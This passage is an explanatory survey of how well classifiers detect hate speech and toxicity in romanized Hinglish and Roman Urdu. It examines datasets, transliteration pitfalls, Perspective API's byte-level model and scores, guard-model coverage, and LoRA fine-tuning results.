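Labelled Hinglish was scarce in 2018, but English already had a public collection of abusive tweets. The version that Mathur's teams used contains 14,509. Several researchers therefore tried to turn Hinglish into rough English, so that a classifier could apply what it had learned from English tweets. Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Mind Your Language*, describe a compact version of this method:

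1. They cleaned each tweet by removing punctuation, links, numbers, emoticons and stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "is".
2. They looked up each remaining word in a transliteration dictionary and then in a Hindi–English one. They added common spelling variants by hand, for a total of about 7,200 word pairs, and compiled a further dictionary of 209 profane words.
3. They represented each word as a list of 100 numbers, learned from the English and converted HEOT tweets, so that words with similar uses had similar numbers.
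4. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in sequence, to sort the English tweets into three classes.
5. They retrained the network on HEOT.

Conversion can go wrong even on a mild sentence. "Coach mera dimaag nahi khata" means "the coach doesn't nag me", but the Hindi idiom for nagging is literally "to eat someone's brain". Suppose the dictionary contains "nahi" ("not") but lacks the common short spelling "nhi":

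| Hinglish | After conversion | Likely reading in English |
|---|---|---|
| coach mera dimaag nahi khata | coach my brain not eat | The coach does not eat my brain |
| coach mera dimaag nhi khata | coach my brain nhi eat | The coach eats my brain |

In the first row, every word is translated correctly, but the idiom is lost and a remark about nagging becomes gruesome, which could cause a false alarm. In the second row, the missing spelling removes the negation and reverses the meaning. "Khata" can also mean "account", so a dictionary with one English word per spelling might produce "coach my brain not account".

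Cleaning can damage the text before conversion starts, because a stopword list made for English would also delete Hindi words that look English, such as "to", "is" and "the" ("were").

Similar errors affected real tweets in HOT. Mathur and colleagues describe a tweet that annotators marked as hateful towards a religious community but the classifier labelled as only abusive. Conversion had replaced a culturally specific term with a general English phrase, which removed the reference to the community. They also say their method does not handle uncommon Hinglish words, including unfamiliar spellings.

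Kapoor and colleagues reported 87% accuracy on HEOT, compared with 57% for an existing English classifier. Their network had also been retrained on labelled Hinglish, so the difference doesn't show how much transferring knowledge from English helped. The original HEOT experiment has the same problem. A network trained only on English classified 58.7% of the converted tweets correctly, barely more than the 53% it would have got by always answering "abusive". After retraining on 2,679 HEOT tweets, it reached 83.9%, but most of that gain could have come from the Hinglish labels.

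The HOT experiments offer a better comparison. Mathur and colleagues trained the same networks on HOT alone and on English tweets followed by HOT. Starting with English raised F1 by 1.6 to 6.8 points, depending on the network and the word representations. That suggests a modest benefit, but some of the published scores can't be right. One version of their final model has a precision of 0.618, a recall of 0.890 and an F1 of 0.888. That precision and recall give an F1 of 0.73, and averaging over classes can't raise it above that. The headline F1 of 0.895 is also too high, since its precision and recall allow at most 0.87.

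### Known insults in known spellings

The way researchers collected these tweets also inflates the scores. A search for profane words finds insults the researchers already know, in the spellings they thought to type. HEOT's abusive tweets came from such a search, and the team added 208 profane words, with spelling variants, to its conversion dictionary. The search terms and dictionary entries probably overlapped a good deal, in which case the dictionary would turn many of the insults in the test tweets into English swear words that the classifier had already learned.

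Suppose a platform receives 1,000 abusive Hinglish posts, and 400 of them contain a word spelled as it appears on the researchers' list. A classifier catches 90% of those 400 but only 40% of the other 600. The classifier's recall is 90% on a test set collected with the list. On the platform, it catches 360 of the first group and 240 of the second, so its recall is 60%.

Searching by hashtag avoids some of this but ties the data to particular events. A classifier trained on tweets about a riot may learn to associate hate with the name of a town or a politician, which helps only on other tweets about the same riot. In the companion *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* on English, Hindi and Marathi, Mandl, Modha and colleagues (2021) ran a weak classifier trained on earlier HASOC data over a large set of English and Hindi tweets and sampled mainly from those it flagged. They added a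 small share of unflagged tweets and some found with profane keywords. Abuse that the earlier classifier couldn't recognize was therefore less likely to enter the new dataset.

Testing on held-out tweets from the same collection doesn't correct for any of this. HEOT's 1,000 test tweets came from the same search and two months as its training tweets. Bohra and colleagues trained on nine-tenths of their data and tested on the remaining tenth, in rotation, but their list of hate words came from the whole dataset. *Mind Your Language* doesn't describe a split of HEOT into training and test tweets. None of these teams reports keeping each writer's tweets on one side of the split, so someone who repeatedly posts the same insult with the same spelling could appear in both training and testing.

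Mandl and colleagues cite experiments in which training on one hate-speech dataset and testing on another cut performance by more than 30%. Mathur and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their own work, where repetitive tweets and uneven classes could make real-world results very different.

The early studies show that a classifier trained on a few thousand labelled Hinglish tweets can recognize much of the abuse in similar tweets, and that training on English alone is a poor substitute. They don't show how well such a classifier would handle new writers, topics or spellings. The datasets remain in circulation, and *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian-language resources, lists Bohra and colleagues' collection among those for Hindi-English hate speech.

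### Hate speech in three forms

More recently, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) did compare Hinglish with Devanagari in *Neither Here Nor There*. They used multilingual encoders, models that turn a sentence into numbers from which a classifier can predict a label. They trained each encoder to detect hate speech in English, Devanagari Hindi or romanized Hinglish, then tested it on all three.

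The table gives macro-F1 for four of the encoders, averaged over three runs. The first two are general multilingual models. Hing-RoBERTa is XLM-R trained further on romanized Hinglish, and the "Mixed" version was also trained on Devanagari text.

| Encoder | English training, Hinglish test | English training, Devanagari test | Devanagari training, Hinglish test | Devanagari training, Devanagari test |
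|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| XLM-R | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Hing-RoBERTa | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Whether the four classifiers did better on Hinglish or Devanagari depended on their training data. After training on English, all four scored 5 to 34 points higher on Hinglish than on Devanagari. After training on Devanagari, all four scored 5 to 18 points lower on Hinglish. This suggests that romanization does not always make abuse harder to detect.

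English words in the Hinglish posts may explain part of the first result. In a separate analysis of Hinglish sentences, Mazumder and colleagues found that every encoder gave more weight to the English words than to the Hindi ones. A classifier could catch an English insult without understanding the Hindi around it, but it would then miss a post whose only insult is in Hindi.

Hing-RoBERTa probably flagged nothing in Devanagari, where it scored 0.39. Four combinations of encoder and training language got the same score, 0.3890, which is almost exactly what a classifier would get by labeling every post in Bohra and colleagues' dataset "normal". The paper cites that dataset, so its hate-speech posts may well come from there. The Mixed version did not fail this way, which suggests that a model adapted to romanized text still needs Devanagari in its training data.

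The Hindi version of a Hinglish post replaces its English words as well as changing its alphabet, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of script. Some of the evaluation data was also machine-translated, and translation can soften or distort an insult.

To narrow the gaps, they took about 21,000 sentences, each in all three forms, and trained the encoders on 80% of them to give the three versions of a sentence similar representations. On Hinglish, this raised the Devanagari-trained Hing-RoBERTa's score from 0.50 to 0.63 but lowered the Devanagari-trained mBERT's from 0.59 to 0.55.

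Larger language models may be less sensitive to script in Hinglish. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) compares questions that mix English with Hindi, Bengali, Marathi or Urdu, in native script and in Latin letters, and finds that neither form was consistently easier for the models. In the health-message study, Khullar and colleagues found that the gap between romanized and native-script messages narrowed for Hindi when their content was the same, but stayed large for Kannada and Telugu. Neither study tests hate speech detection, where the classification can depend on one oddly spelled word.

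### Coverage in recent safety tools

Support for Hinglish in safety tools is patchy. *UNITYAI-GUARD* (Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, covers Hindi and Hinglish but no other Indian language. Meta's Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages, of which Hindi is the only Indian one, and the paper doesn't mention any Hinglish support. A list of supported languages is little evidence of accuracy, and "Hindi" on such a list may mean only Hindi written in Devanagari.

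UnityAI-Guard detects toxic text in Hindi, Telugu, Marathi, Urdu, Punjabi and Tamil. Its training set had 567,651 examples, and its test set had about 5,000 per language, split roughly evenly between toxic and neutral. The best Hindi version had an F1 of 86.0%. It missed 18% of the toxic test items and, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged about 9% of the neutral ones.

The team says it considered transliteration and code-mixing when building the dataset, but it gives no separate score for romanized text. The website can convert Latin typing to native script, which would help a person using the demo but not a platform that receives romanized posts and sends them on unchanged. A sample request in the documentation contains a romanized Hindi insult. The sample response marks it as toxic but gives a toxicity score of only 21.76, with a confidence of 78.24, and the paper doesn't explain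 how to interpret the two numbers together.

UnityAI-Guard also has some of the keyword problem, because the team used human judgments but also automatically labelled text as toxic if it contained certain terms. A classifier can do well on such labels by recognizing the listed words, even in posts that quote or discuss them. The system also takes a language code with each request, because a word that is neutral in one Indian language can be offensive in another. For romanized text, a platform would have to get that code from the kind of language identifier that often confuses Hindi with Urdu.

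Newer guard models cover more Indian languages, but not necessarily as people type them. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Google model to screen prompts and answers in English and ten Indian languages. They produced most of the Indian-language data by translating an existing safety dataset with Google Translate, which normally returns Hindi in Devanagari with standard spelling. *IndicGuard* lists code-mixed conversation among the difficulties of moderating Indian languages, but Hinglish is not one of its eleven main evaluation languages, so the main results don't show how much harmful Hinglish the model would miss.

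## Hinglish in Google's Perspective API

Perspective API is a free toxicity classifier that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to drive someone out of a discussion. It can also score threats, insults and other categories. Jigsaw (2021) reported that it handled 500 million requests a day.

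Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 supported languages, with separate entries for Hindi and Hinglish, the only romanized form included. The list has Arabic but not Arabizi, and Urdu was never supported in either script. A platform could have submitted Roman Urdu as Hinglish, since everyday Hindi and Urdu share much of their vocabulary, but Jigsaw published no test of how well that would work.

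Perspective originally had a separate model for each language, and it was late to add Hindi. In late 2020 it still didn't accept Hindi in Devanagari, as Ghosh Roy, Narayan and colleagues (2020) found when they wanted its scores for a hate-speech competition. In an example from *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021), the older system gave a short English sentence containing an English swear word a score of 0.97, but only 0.10 when the swear word was replaced with a Hindi one of the same meaning, written in Latin letters.

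On December 9, 2021, Jigsaw added ten languages to Perspective API, including Hindi and Hinglish, all served by one new model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model works and labels the Hinglish data HI-Latn, for Hindi in Latin script.

### Reading bytes instead of tokens

The model reads text as the bytes a computer stores it in, rather than as tokens from a fixed subword vocabulary. A basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character takes three, so "pyar" ("love") is 4 bytes and प्यार is 15.

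*"Hinglish" Language* (2019) lists "pyaar", "pyar" and "pyr" as spellings of the same word. Perspective's new model handles such variants with a method from *Charformer* (Tay, Tran and colleagues, 2021). The method represents each byte as a list of numbers and blends in some information from the neighboring bytes. It then divides the message into blocks of one byte, and separately into blocks of two, three and four, and represents each block by the average of its bytes' lists.

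Every byte therefore belongs to four candidate blocks. If the word comes at the start of a message, these are the candidates for the letter *y*:

| Spelling | One byte | Two bytes | Three bytes | Four bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyaar | y | py | pya | pyaa |
| pyar | y | py | pya | pyar |
| pyr | y | py | pyr | pyr and the next space |

A small learned function gives each candidate a score. The softmax function turns the four scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the blocks "y", "py", "pya" and "pyar" scored 0, 1, 2 and 1, their weights would be about 7%, 20%, 53% and 20%. The model adds up the four blocks in those proportions, so its representation of this position would be mostly "pya" with some of the other three.

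Finally, it averages neighboring positions in pairs, which halves the sequence length and saves a good deal of computation. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then processes the whole message in this shortened form and produces the toxicity score.

If the training data contained "pyaar" and "pyar" but never "pyr", the new spelling would share two of its four blocks at the letter *y* with the familiar ones, so its input would be partly familiar to the byte-level model. A subword tokenizer might split "pyr" into tokens that don't appear in either familiar spelling. Its splits are also fixed before training, whereas the byte-level model learns which blocks to favor.

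However, unrelated words can also share blocks. "Pyaz", which means "onion", has three blocks in common with "pyar" at the letter *y*, while "pyr" has only two. The model still has to learn from examples which spelling differences matter. Dropped vowels are also difficult because each block is an unbroken run of bytes. "Pyaar" contains the letters of "pyr" in order, but no block contains only those three. Tay and colleagues expect a similar problem in languages where other letters interrupt the parts of a word. The Transformer can combine information from separate blocks, but it has to learn to do so.

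### The scores for romanized Hindi

Lees and colleagues trained the classifiers on 38 million labelled comments, most of them in English. The training data included Hindi in both Devanagari and romanized form. The evaluation set had 1.3 million comments, spread roughly evenly over 12 languages. It included romanized Hindi (HI-Latn) but not Devanagari Hindi, so the results can't show whether the script made a difference.

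The metric is AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows two byte-level models and three that use subword tokens. The custom mBERT is a multilingual model that Google pretrained on online comments, and mT5 is a general multilingual model. The number of parameters, the values a model adjusts in training, is a rough measure of its size.

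| Model | Input | Parameters | HI-Latn | English | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom mBERT | Subword | 235 million | 0.832 | 0.982 | 0.840 |
| mT5, small | Subword | 148 million | 0.962 | 0.969 | 0.878 |
| mT5, base | Subword | 278 million | 0.967 | 0.973 | 0.906 |
| Byte-level, smaller | Bytes | 102 million | 0.954 | 0.977 | 0.910 |
| Byte-level, larger | Bytes | 268 million | 0.968 | 0.977 | 0.919 |

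Jigsaw deployed the larger byte-level model. It would rank a toxic Hinglish comment below a harmless one in about 3% of pairs, compared with 17% for the custom mBERT.

That gap is weaker evidence for byte input than it seems, because other models with subword tokens did well. The larger mT5 model uses subword tokens and scored 0.967, almost the same as the best byte-level model, which is of similar size. The smaller mT5 model beat the smaller byte-level model by 0.8 points, though the mT5 model had more parameters. Subword tokens alone therefore don't explain the custom mBERT's weaker result on Hinglish.

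Pretraining data is a more likely explanation. Google pretrained the custom mBERT only on comments, but mT5 was pretrained on mC4, the web collection that includes some romanized Hindi. According to *mT5* (2020), "Hindi (Latin)" made up 0.43% of that model's training data. The byte-level models were pretrained on both the comments and mC4, with equal amounts of mC4 text from each target language, so romanized Hindi may have had a larger share. The custom mBERT also did badly on Japanese and Arabic, at 0.649 and 0.762, so its weakness wasn't specific to romanized text. The models also differ in design and training method, so these results don't prove that mC4 made the difference.

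The evidence for byte input is better in English. Tay and colleagues compared models of similar size on Civil Comments, a set of comments labelled for toxicity. A subword model got 81.2% right, a plain byte-level model 82.8% and one with learned blocks 83.0%. On Wikipedia comments the figures were 91.5%, 93.2% and 92.7%, so reading bytes seems to have helped more than learning blocks did. The subword results came from an earlier paper, so the comparison is a little less secure.

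Two small studies of Hindi-English text are relevant to the same question, though neither is about toxicity. In *Detection of Emotions in Hindi-English Code Mixed Text Data* (2021), a network that built words from their characters was 4 points more accurate than one with a fixed list of words. But it beat a simple word-based method by only 1.5 points, too little to be meaningful with 1,589 sentences. *Towards Sub-Word Level Compositions for Sentiment Analysis of Hindi-English Code Mixed Text* (2016) found that learned groups of characters worked better than characters alone. Both results favor using the parts of words, which subword tokenization also does to some extent. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models on the same Hinglish comments, one using bytes and the other using subword tokens.

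### Were the comments really typed in Hinglish?

How informative the HI-Latn score is depends on the comments in the dataset. Lees and colleagues say that the dataset came from live traffic to Perspective, was "translated to multiple languages", and was labelled by human annotators. They don't say which comments were translated, or how any translations were converted into Latin-script Hindi. The HI-Latn set could consist of comments that people typed in Hinglish, English comments translated and then romanized, or both.

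Some evidence suggests that the comments include real Hinglish written by people. Of the comments the team later identified as mixing languages, 8,520 contained substantial romanized Hindi. People often write that way, and a translation program is less likely to leave so much English in place. But the team selected these comments with a language detector, which could have mistaken other text for Hindi.

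The deployed model scored higher on HI-Latn (0.968) than on any other language except English and Chinese, and well above Portuguese (0.888) and Russian (0.907). Such a high score is surprising for text with no standard spelling, which gives some reason to doubt it. One possible explanation is that the test text was romanized by machine and so had regular spelling. In the language-identification test by Madhani and colleagues, scores were about 16 points higher on machine-romanized sentences than on those romanized by people. However, the test comments differed by language, so the Hinglish ones may have been more clear-cut. The 0.968 is best read as the score on Jigsaw's own test set, and performance on freely typed Hinglish is still unknown.

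The test of code-mixed comments doesn't settle this either. Lees and colleagues selected 32,196 comments in which the language detector assigned at least a quarter of the text to each of two or more languages. The deployed model scored 0.902, the larger mT5 model 0.873 and the older Perspective 0.716. The older system didn't support some of the languages, so the team sent comments in those languages to its English model, which put it at a disadvantage.

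English appeared in 97% of these comments, Portuguese in 39%, romanized Hindi in 26% and Indonesian in 20%. Arabic and Russian appeared in only 2% each. Lees and colleagues acknowledge that English and other languages in Latin script dominate the set. They give no separate result for Hinglish, so the 3-point lead over mT5 may well have come from the other languages. In the main test, the deployed model beat the larger mT5 by 3.8 points on Portuguese and 2.8 on Indonesian, but by only 0.1 on HI-Latn.

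### A much weaker result from outside

Das, Saha and colleagues (2022), at the Indian Institute of Technology, Kharagpur, tested Perspective in the same month that its Hinglish support began. For *HateCheckHIn*, they wrote sentence templates that expressed hatred in different ways and filled them with the names of ten groups, defined by religion, caste, gender and other traits. They counted a sentence as flagged if its toxicity score passed 0.5. For comparison, they fine-tuned two copies of mBERT, each on a different Hindi dataset.

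| Hateful sentences | Number | Flagged by Perspective | By first mBERT | By second mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | 3,338 | 69.7% | 69.1% | 53.5% |
| Romanized Hindi | 310 | 25.5% | 0% | 59.0% |
| English with Devanagari Hindi | 150 | 66.0% | 49.3% | 46.7% |
| English with romanized Hindi | 160 | 46.3% | 5.0% | 65.0% |

Perspective missed about three-quarters of the hateful sentences in romanized Hindi, compared with 30% in Devanagari. These two sets are not closely matched, because the Devanagari sentences cover many more kinds of hate. The two mixed-language sets are better matched, since they seem to use largely similar templates and differ mainly in the script of the Hindi part. Perspective scored about 20 points lower on the romanized version.

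The two mBERT columns are also relevant to the question of byte input, because the models share a design and a tokenizer, yet one caught none of the romanized hate and the other caught 59%. The first readily flagged Devanagari text, including two-thirds of the harmless sentences in the test, but appears to have treated anything in Latin letters as acceptable. The second may have been no better at interpreting romanized Hindi. It flagged 38% of the harmless Devanagari sentences, and the test includes no harmless romanized sentences to show whether it simply tended to flag unfamiliar text. The lack of such sentences also leaves Perspective's false-alarm rate on romanized Hindi unknown.

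The romanized sentences may not have reached the new model. Das and colleagues don't give the exact date or say which language they specified. Perspective had not supported Devanagari before the launch, so a 70% success rate on Devanagari text suggests that the new model was already running. It handled requests marked as either Hindi or Hinglish, so confusing the two would have made no difference. But a romanized sentence marked as English would have gone to the older, separate English model.

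Even if every sentence reached the new model, the result could be consistent with an AUC of 0.968. Suppose three toxic Hinglish comments score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45, and three harmless ones score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 misses all three toxic comments. Lees and colleagues do not report a miss rate for Hinglish at any threshold.

Perspective's scores shift between languages. *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 hateful sentences into several languages, including Hindi, and found higher average scores in German and Portuguese. Of the 50 sentences, 34 scored higher in Portuguese than in English. A platform that set its threshold on English comments would therefore have needed to recheck it on Hinglish.

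The templates may also have been harder or less typical than Jigsaw's test comments. They often express hatred of a group without swearing, and at least one has a *b* in a Hindi word where most Hindi speakers would type *v*. The 310 romanized sentences came from only 31 templates, so a few hard or unusual templates could change the result by several points.

### Closure at the end of 2026

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another service. It attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

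*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Some used it to measure abuse on social media, and others used it to filter training data for language models or grade the models' output. Once the service closes, no one can rerun its scores to check these results. Reproducing them was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the models without publishing version numbers. In one case the paper cites, rescoring a well-known set of prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%.

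To preserve some of this record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, along with the language Perspective detected for each. The datasets include *HateCheckHIn*, scored between May and August 2026, so researchers can still check whether Perspective got better at romanized Hindi after 2021. The archive doesn't include scores for new text, so researchers who want to compare several spellings of the same Hinglish comment, or add the harmless sentences that *HateCheckHIn* lacks, have until the end of December to score them with Perspective. Jigsaw's HI-Latn test set is proprietary. Hartmann and colleagues have asked the company to release its model versions for each language and its instructions to annotators.

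Jigsaw names no successor, and the alternatives that others suggest offer little support for Hinglish. Hartmann and colleagues assess Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, but don't report support for romanized Hindi in any of them. Detoxify covers seven languages and was trained on Jigsaw's public competition data, which has no Hindi. Moderation API, a company that presents its service as a replacement for Perspective, has a toxicity model for 13 languages, not including Hindi in any script, though the company says in its documentation that the model might work in untested languages.

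At least one small model, RotaVision's *sakshi-guard-mix*, has documented support for Hinglish. It labels Hinglish, Hindi and English text as safe or toxic, and the company says that adding romanized copies of Devanagari examples to the training data improved its results on code-mixed text. RotaVision built the model for its own system for supervising AI agents, where a person reviews flagged messages and the model never blocks anything by itself. The company doesn't present it as a successor to Perspective.

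## Fine-tuning classifiers on Roman Urdu comments

Perspective API never supported Urdu in either script, so platforms that wanted to screen Roman Urdu needed another classifier. Researchers have been training Roman Urdu classifiers since about 2020, and published scores are now high. *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Zubair, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on Roman Urdu comments. The best had an F1 of 0.56 before fine-tuning and 0.94 afterwards. Labelled examples clearly help, but the 0.56 probably understates what the models could already do, and the 0.94 may not carry over to comments from other sources.

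### The comments

The comments come from a corpus that Saeed, Ashraf and colleagues (2021) built for *Roman Urdu Toxic Comment Classification*. They searched Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and several Roman Urdu websites for comments on politics, religion, celebrities and other contentious topics, and discarded any written entirely in English or in Urdu script. Two native speakers labelled all 72,771 comments, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two was high, with a kappa of 0.82, far above the 0.47 for HASOC's Hinglish tweets. In the final corpus, 13,097 comments (18%) are labelled toxic and 59,674 non-toxic.

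"Toxic" covered abuse, obscenity, threats, insults and hatred of a group. A plain complaint such as "nokia 3310 acha fone nahi hai" ("the Nokia 3310 is not a good phone") counted as non-toxic. Zubair and colleagues describe their task as hate speech detection, but their classifiers learned the broader category of toxicity.

Saeed, Khalil and Kamiran (2025) reused the labelled comments for *Urdu Toxic Comment Classification With PURUTT Corpus Development*. The resulting corpus, PURUTT, has each comment in both Roman Urdu and Urdu script.

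Other Roman Urdu datasets are smaller. *Hate-Speech and Offensive Language Detection in Roman Urdu* introduced RUHSOLD, with 10,012 tweets, and *Hate Speech Detection in Roman Urdu* (2021) introduced HS-RU-20, with 5,000. RU-HSD-30K has 30,000 tweets, 49% of them labelled as hate. For *Slur and Emoji Aware Models for Hate and Sentiment Detection*, Raza, Umar and Awan collected Instagram comments on transgender-related content and compiled a list of slurs.

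### LoRA and QLoRA

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in pretraining. With 7 billion weights, this takes a great deal of memory, because the computer also has to store working values for each weight it updates. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small update to some of the model's matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

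W is an original matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns. B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The product BA is the same size as W, so the two can be added. The rank, *r*, is small, and α sets the strength of the update. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

Zubair and colleagues set *r* to 16 and α to 8. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. B and A each contain 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 values, so LoRA trains 131,072 values, or 0.8% as many. The team applied LoRA to only some matrices, so for Mistral, which has 7 billion weights, it trained about 7.2 million values, or 0.1% as many.

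QLoRA saves more memory than LoRA by compressing the fixed weights, typically from 16 bits each to 4. For 7 billion weights, that reduces storage from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5. Zubair and colleagues call their method LoRA, but they list 4-bit compression among their settings, so it is effectively QLoRA.

Sixty percent of the comments went to training, 20% to choosing the best version of each model and 20% to testing. Toxic comments were scarce, so errors on them counted about 4.6 times as much in training as errors on non-toxic ones. Each model went through the training comments twice, which took three to seven hours on an Nvidia A100 chip.

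### Before and after

The first author's master's thesis, Zubair (2025), *Hate Speech Classification in Roman Urdu*, contains the same experiments along with counts of correct and incorrect flags. The percentages below are calculated from those counts. The test set had 2,582 toxic and 11,973 non-toxic comments. The F1 scores are macro-F1.

| Model | Toxic flagged, before | Non-toxic flagged, before | F1, before | Toxic flagged, after | Non-toxic flagged, after | F1, after |
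|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 18% | 0.56 | 90% | 2% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 93% | 0.21 | 89% | 2% | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2B | 91% | 93% | 0.21 | 86% | 4% | 0.91 |
| mBERT | over 99% | over 99% | 0.15 | 71% | 7% | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 15% | 13% | 0.51 | 69% | 13% | 0.75 |
| Falcon 7B | 80% | 79% | 0.32 | Unclear | Unclear | 0.75 or 0.92 |

The results for fine-tuned Falcon are unclear. The thesis lists identical counts for Falcon and DeepSeek, probably because of a copying error, and the 2026 paper reports two different F1 scores for Falcon.

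Before fine-tuning, every model except Mistral flagged toxic and non-toxic comments at almost the same rate. None matched the 82% accuracy of always answering "non-toxic".

The test setup may explain the low score before fine-tuning. A language model adapted to sort text into two classes needs an extra layer that converts its output into two scores. That layer normally starts with random values, so its scores are meaningless before training. Zubair and colleagues describe picking the class with the higher predicted probability, but they don't mention a prompt asking the models whether a comment was toxic. If they used an untrained layer, the models would probably have done just as badly on English, and the rise from 0.56 to 0.94 doesn't measure how much Roman Urdu the models learned.

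Fine-tuned Mistral missed 257 toxic comments, or 10%, and wrongly flagged 264 non-toxic ones. mBERT missed 29% after training on the same labels, so the choice of pretrained model also matters. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Gemma, with 2 billion weights, beat DeepSeek, with 7 billion.

### What older classifiers could do

The 2021 study offers a better baseline. Saeed and colleagues' best classifier, which combined the votes of several models, had an F1 of 86.35% on the toxic class alone, while Mistral's 93.87% is an average over both classes. When both are measured the same way, Mistral's lead falls from 7.5 points to about 3.6.

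| Classifier | F1, toxic class | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, 2021 | 83.1% | 16% | 4% |
| Combined models, 2021 | 86.4% | 17% | 2% |
| mBERT with LoRA | 70.5% | 29% | 7% |
| Gemma 2B with LoRA | 85.1% | 14% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B with LoRA | 89.9% | 10% | 2% |

The comparison is approximate because Saeed and colleagues trained on 80% of the comments and rotated the test set, while the LoRA models trained on 60%. The support vector machine had no pretraining in any language and received each comment only as a weighted list of words, yet it identified 84% of the toxic comments. A classifier can evidently do well on this corpus by learning which written forms tend to appear in toxic comments.

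Saeed and colleagues' combined classifier missed some insults with rare spellings. Among the misses they examined, one spelling occurred only twice in the corpus and another only once. The classifier also wrongly flagged a harmless question about whether someone would rather be learned or "jahil" ("illiterate"), apparently because "jahil" is often used as an insult.

The evidence for using parts of words is mixed. One of the team's networks had an F1 of 83.8% with whole-word representations and 85.6% with representations built partly from runs of five letters. But on the tweets in HS-RU-20, counts of single words worked better than runs of letters, which the researchers attributed to spelling variation.

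### Ten examples in a prompt

In the thesis, Zubair also tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, using instructions that defined toxic and non-toxic comments. With the instructions alone, the model was 72.3% accurate and had a macro-F1 of 0.67. Adding five toxic and five non-toxic examples to the prompt raised these to 91.0% and 0.86. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Zubair, Asif and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results.

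The published averages imply that, with no examples, GPT-3.5 missed only about 5% of toxic comments but flagged about a third of the non-toxic ones. With ten examples, it missed about 12% and flagged about 8%. Its main problem was therefore false alarms, unlike Perspective's in the romanized Hindi test.

The improvement suggests that GPT-3.5 could already read most of the comments and mainly needed examples of how strict the annotators were. Ten short comments can provide those examples, though they are too few to teach a model the many spellings of Roman Urdu.

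However, the researchers took the ten examples in the prompt from the same batch of 100 comments that GPT-3.5 then had to classify. The prompt therefore included the labels for five of the roughly 18 toxic comments in a typical batch. If GPT-3.5 got those five right, it missed about one in six of the others. Excluding the examples would still leave a large reduction in false alarms, but it would widen fine-tuned Mistral's lead in catching toxic comments.

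*Beyond Fine-Tuning* also tested prompt tuning, a method between prompting and fine-tuning, on mBERT. The researchers added a short Roman Urdu phrase with a blank to each comment and trained the model to fill the blank with a word that stood for a label, such as "nafrat" ("hatred") or "pyaar" ("love"). With 128 training comments, the best version had an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.82 for LoRA, which used about 43,700. (The paper's abstract gives 0.87 for prompt tuning, but its tables give 0.69.) Much of the benefit of labeled data may come from the first hundred or so comments, although a platform would still want the much lower error rates of the best LoRA models.

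### Translating first

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with QLoRA for Offensive Language Detection*, Hussain, Qasim and colleagues (2025) used 46,026 comments in Roman Urdu mixed with English, mostly from Facebook, to train and test classifiers. Three bilingual annotators had labelled 24,026 of the comments offensive and 22,000 not offensive. After training on 80% of the comments, Llama 3 8B had an F1 of 91.5% on the rest, followed by Mistral 7B with 89.7% and Llama 2 7B with 88.4%. Two smaller models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, had 85.4% and 83.6%.

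But the team ran every comment through Google Translate before training or testing. For example, a classifier would receive "You are a very rude person" instead of "Tum bohat badtameez insaan ho". The classifiers therefore learned to recognize offensive English, while the translation software had to handle the Roman Urdu spelling.

A platform with a good English classifier might reasonably prefer translation, but the classifier can't recover an insult that the translator softens or misreads. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to translated text. They didn't train the same models on the original comments, so their study doesn't show whether translation helped. Their scores also can't be compared directly with Zubair's, because the comments were different and more than half were offensive.

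### Lexical normalization

Lexical normalization keeps the text in Roman Urdu but maps variant spellings to a single form. A normalizer might shorten repeated letters, group words that sound alike and replace each word with the most common spelling in its group. It could turn "khoobsoorat", "khobsorat" and "khubsoorat" into "khubsurat" ("beautiful"). If an insult appears five times in each of four spellings, the classifier then learns from 20 examples of one word instead of five examples each of four seemingly unrelated words.

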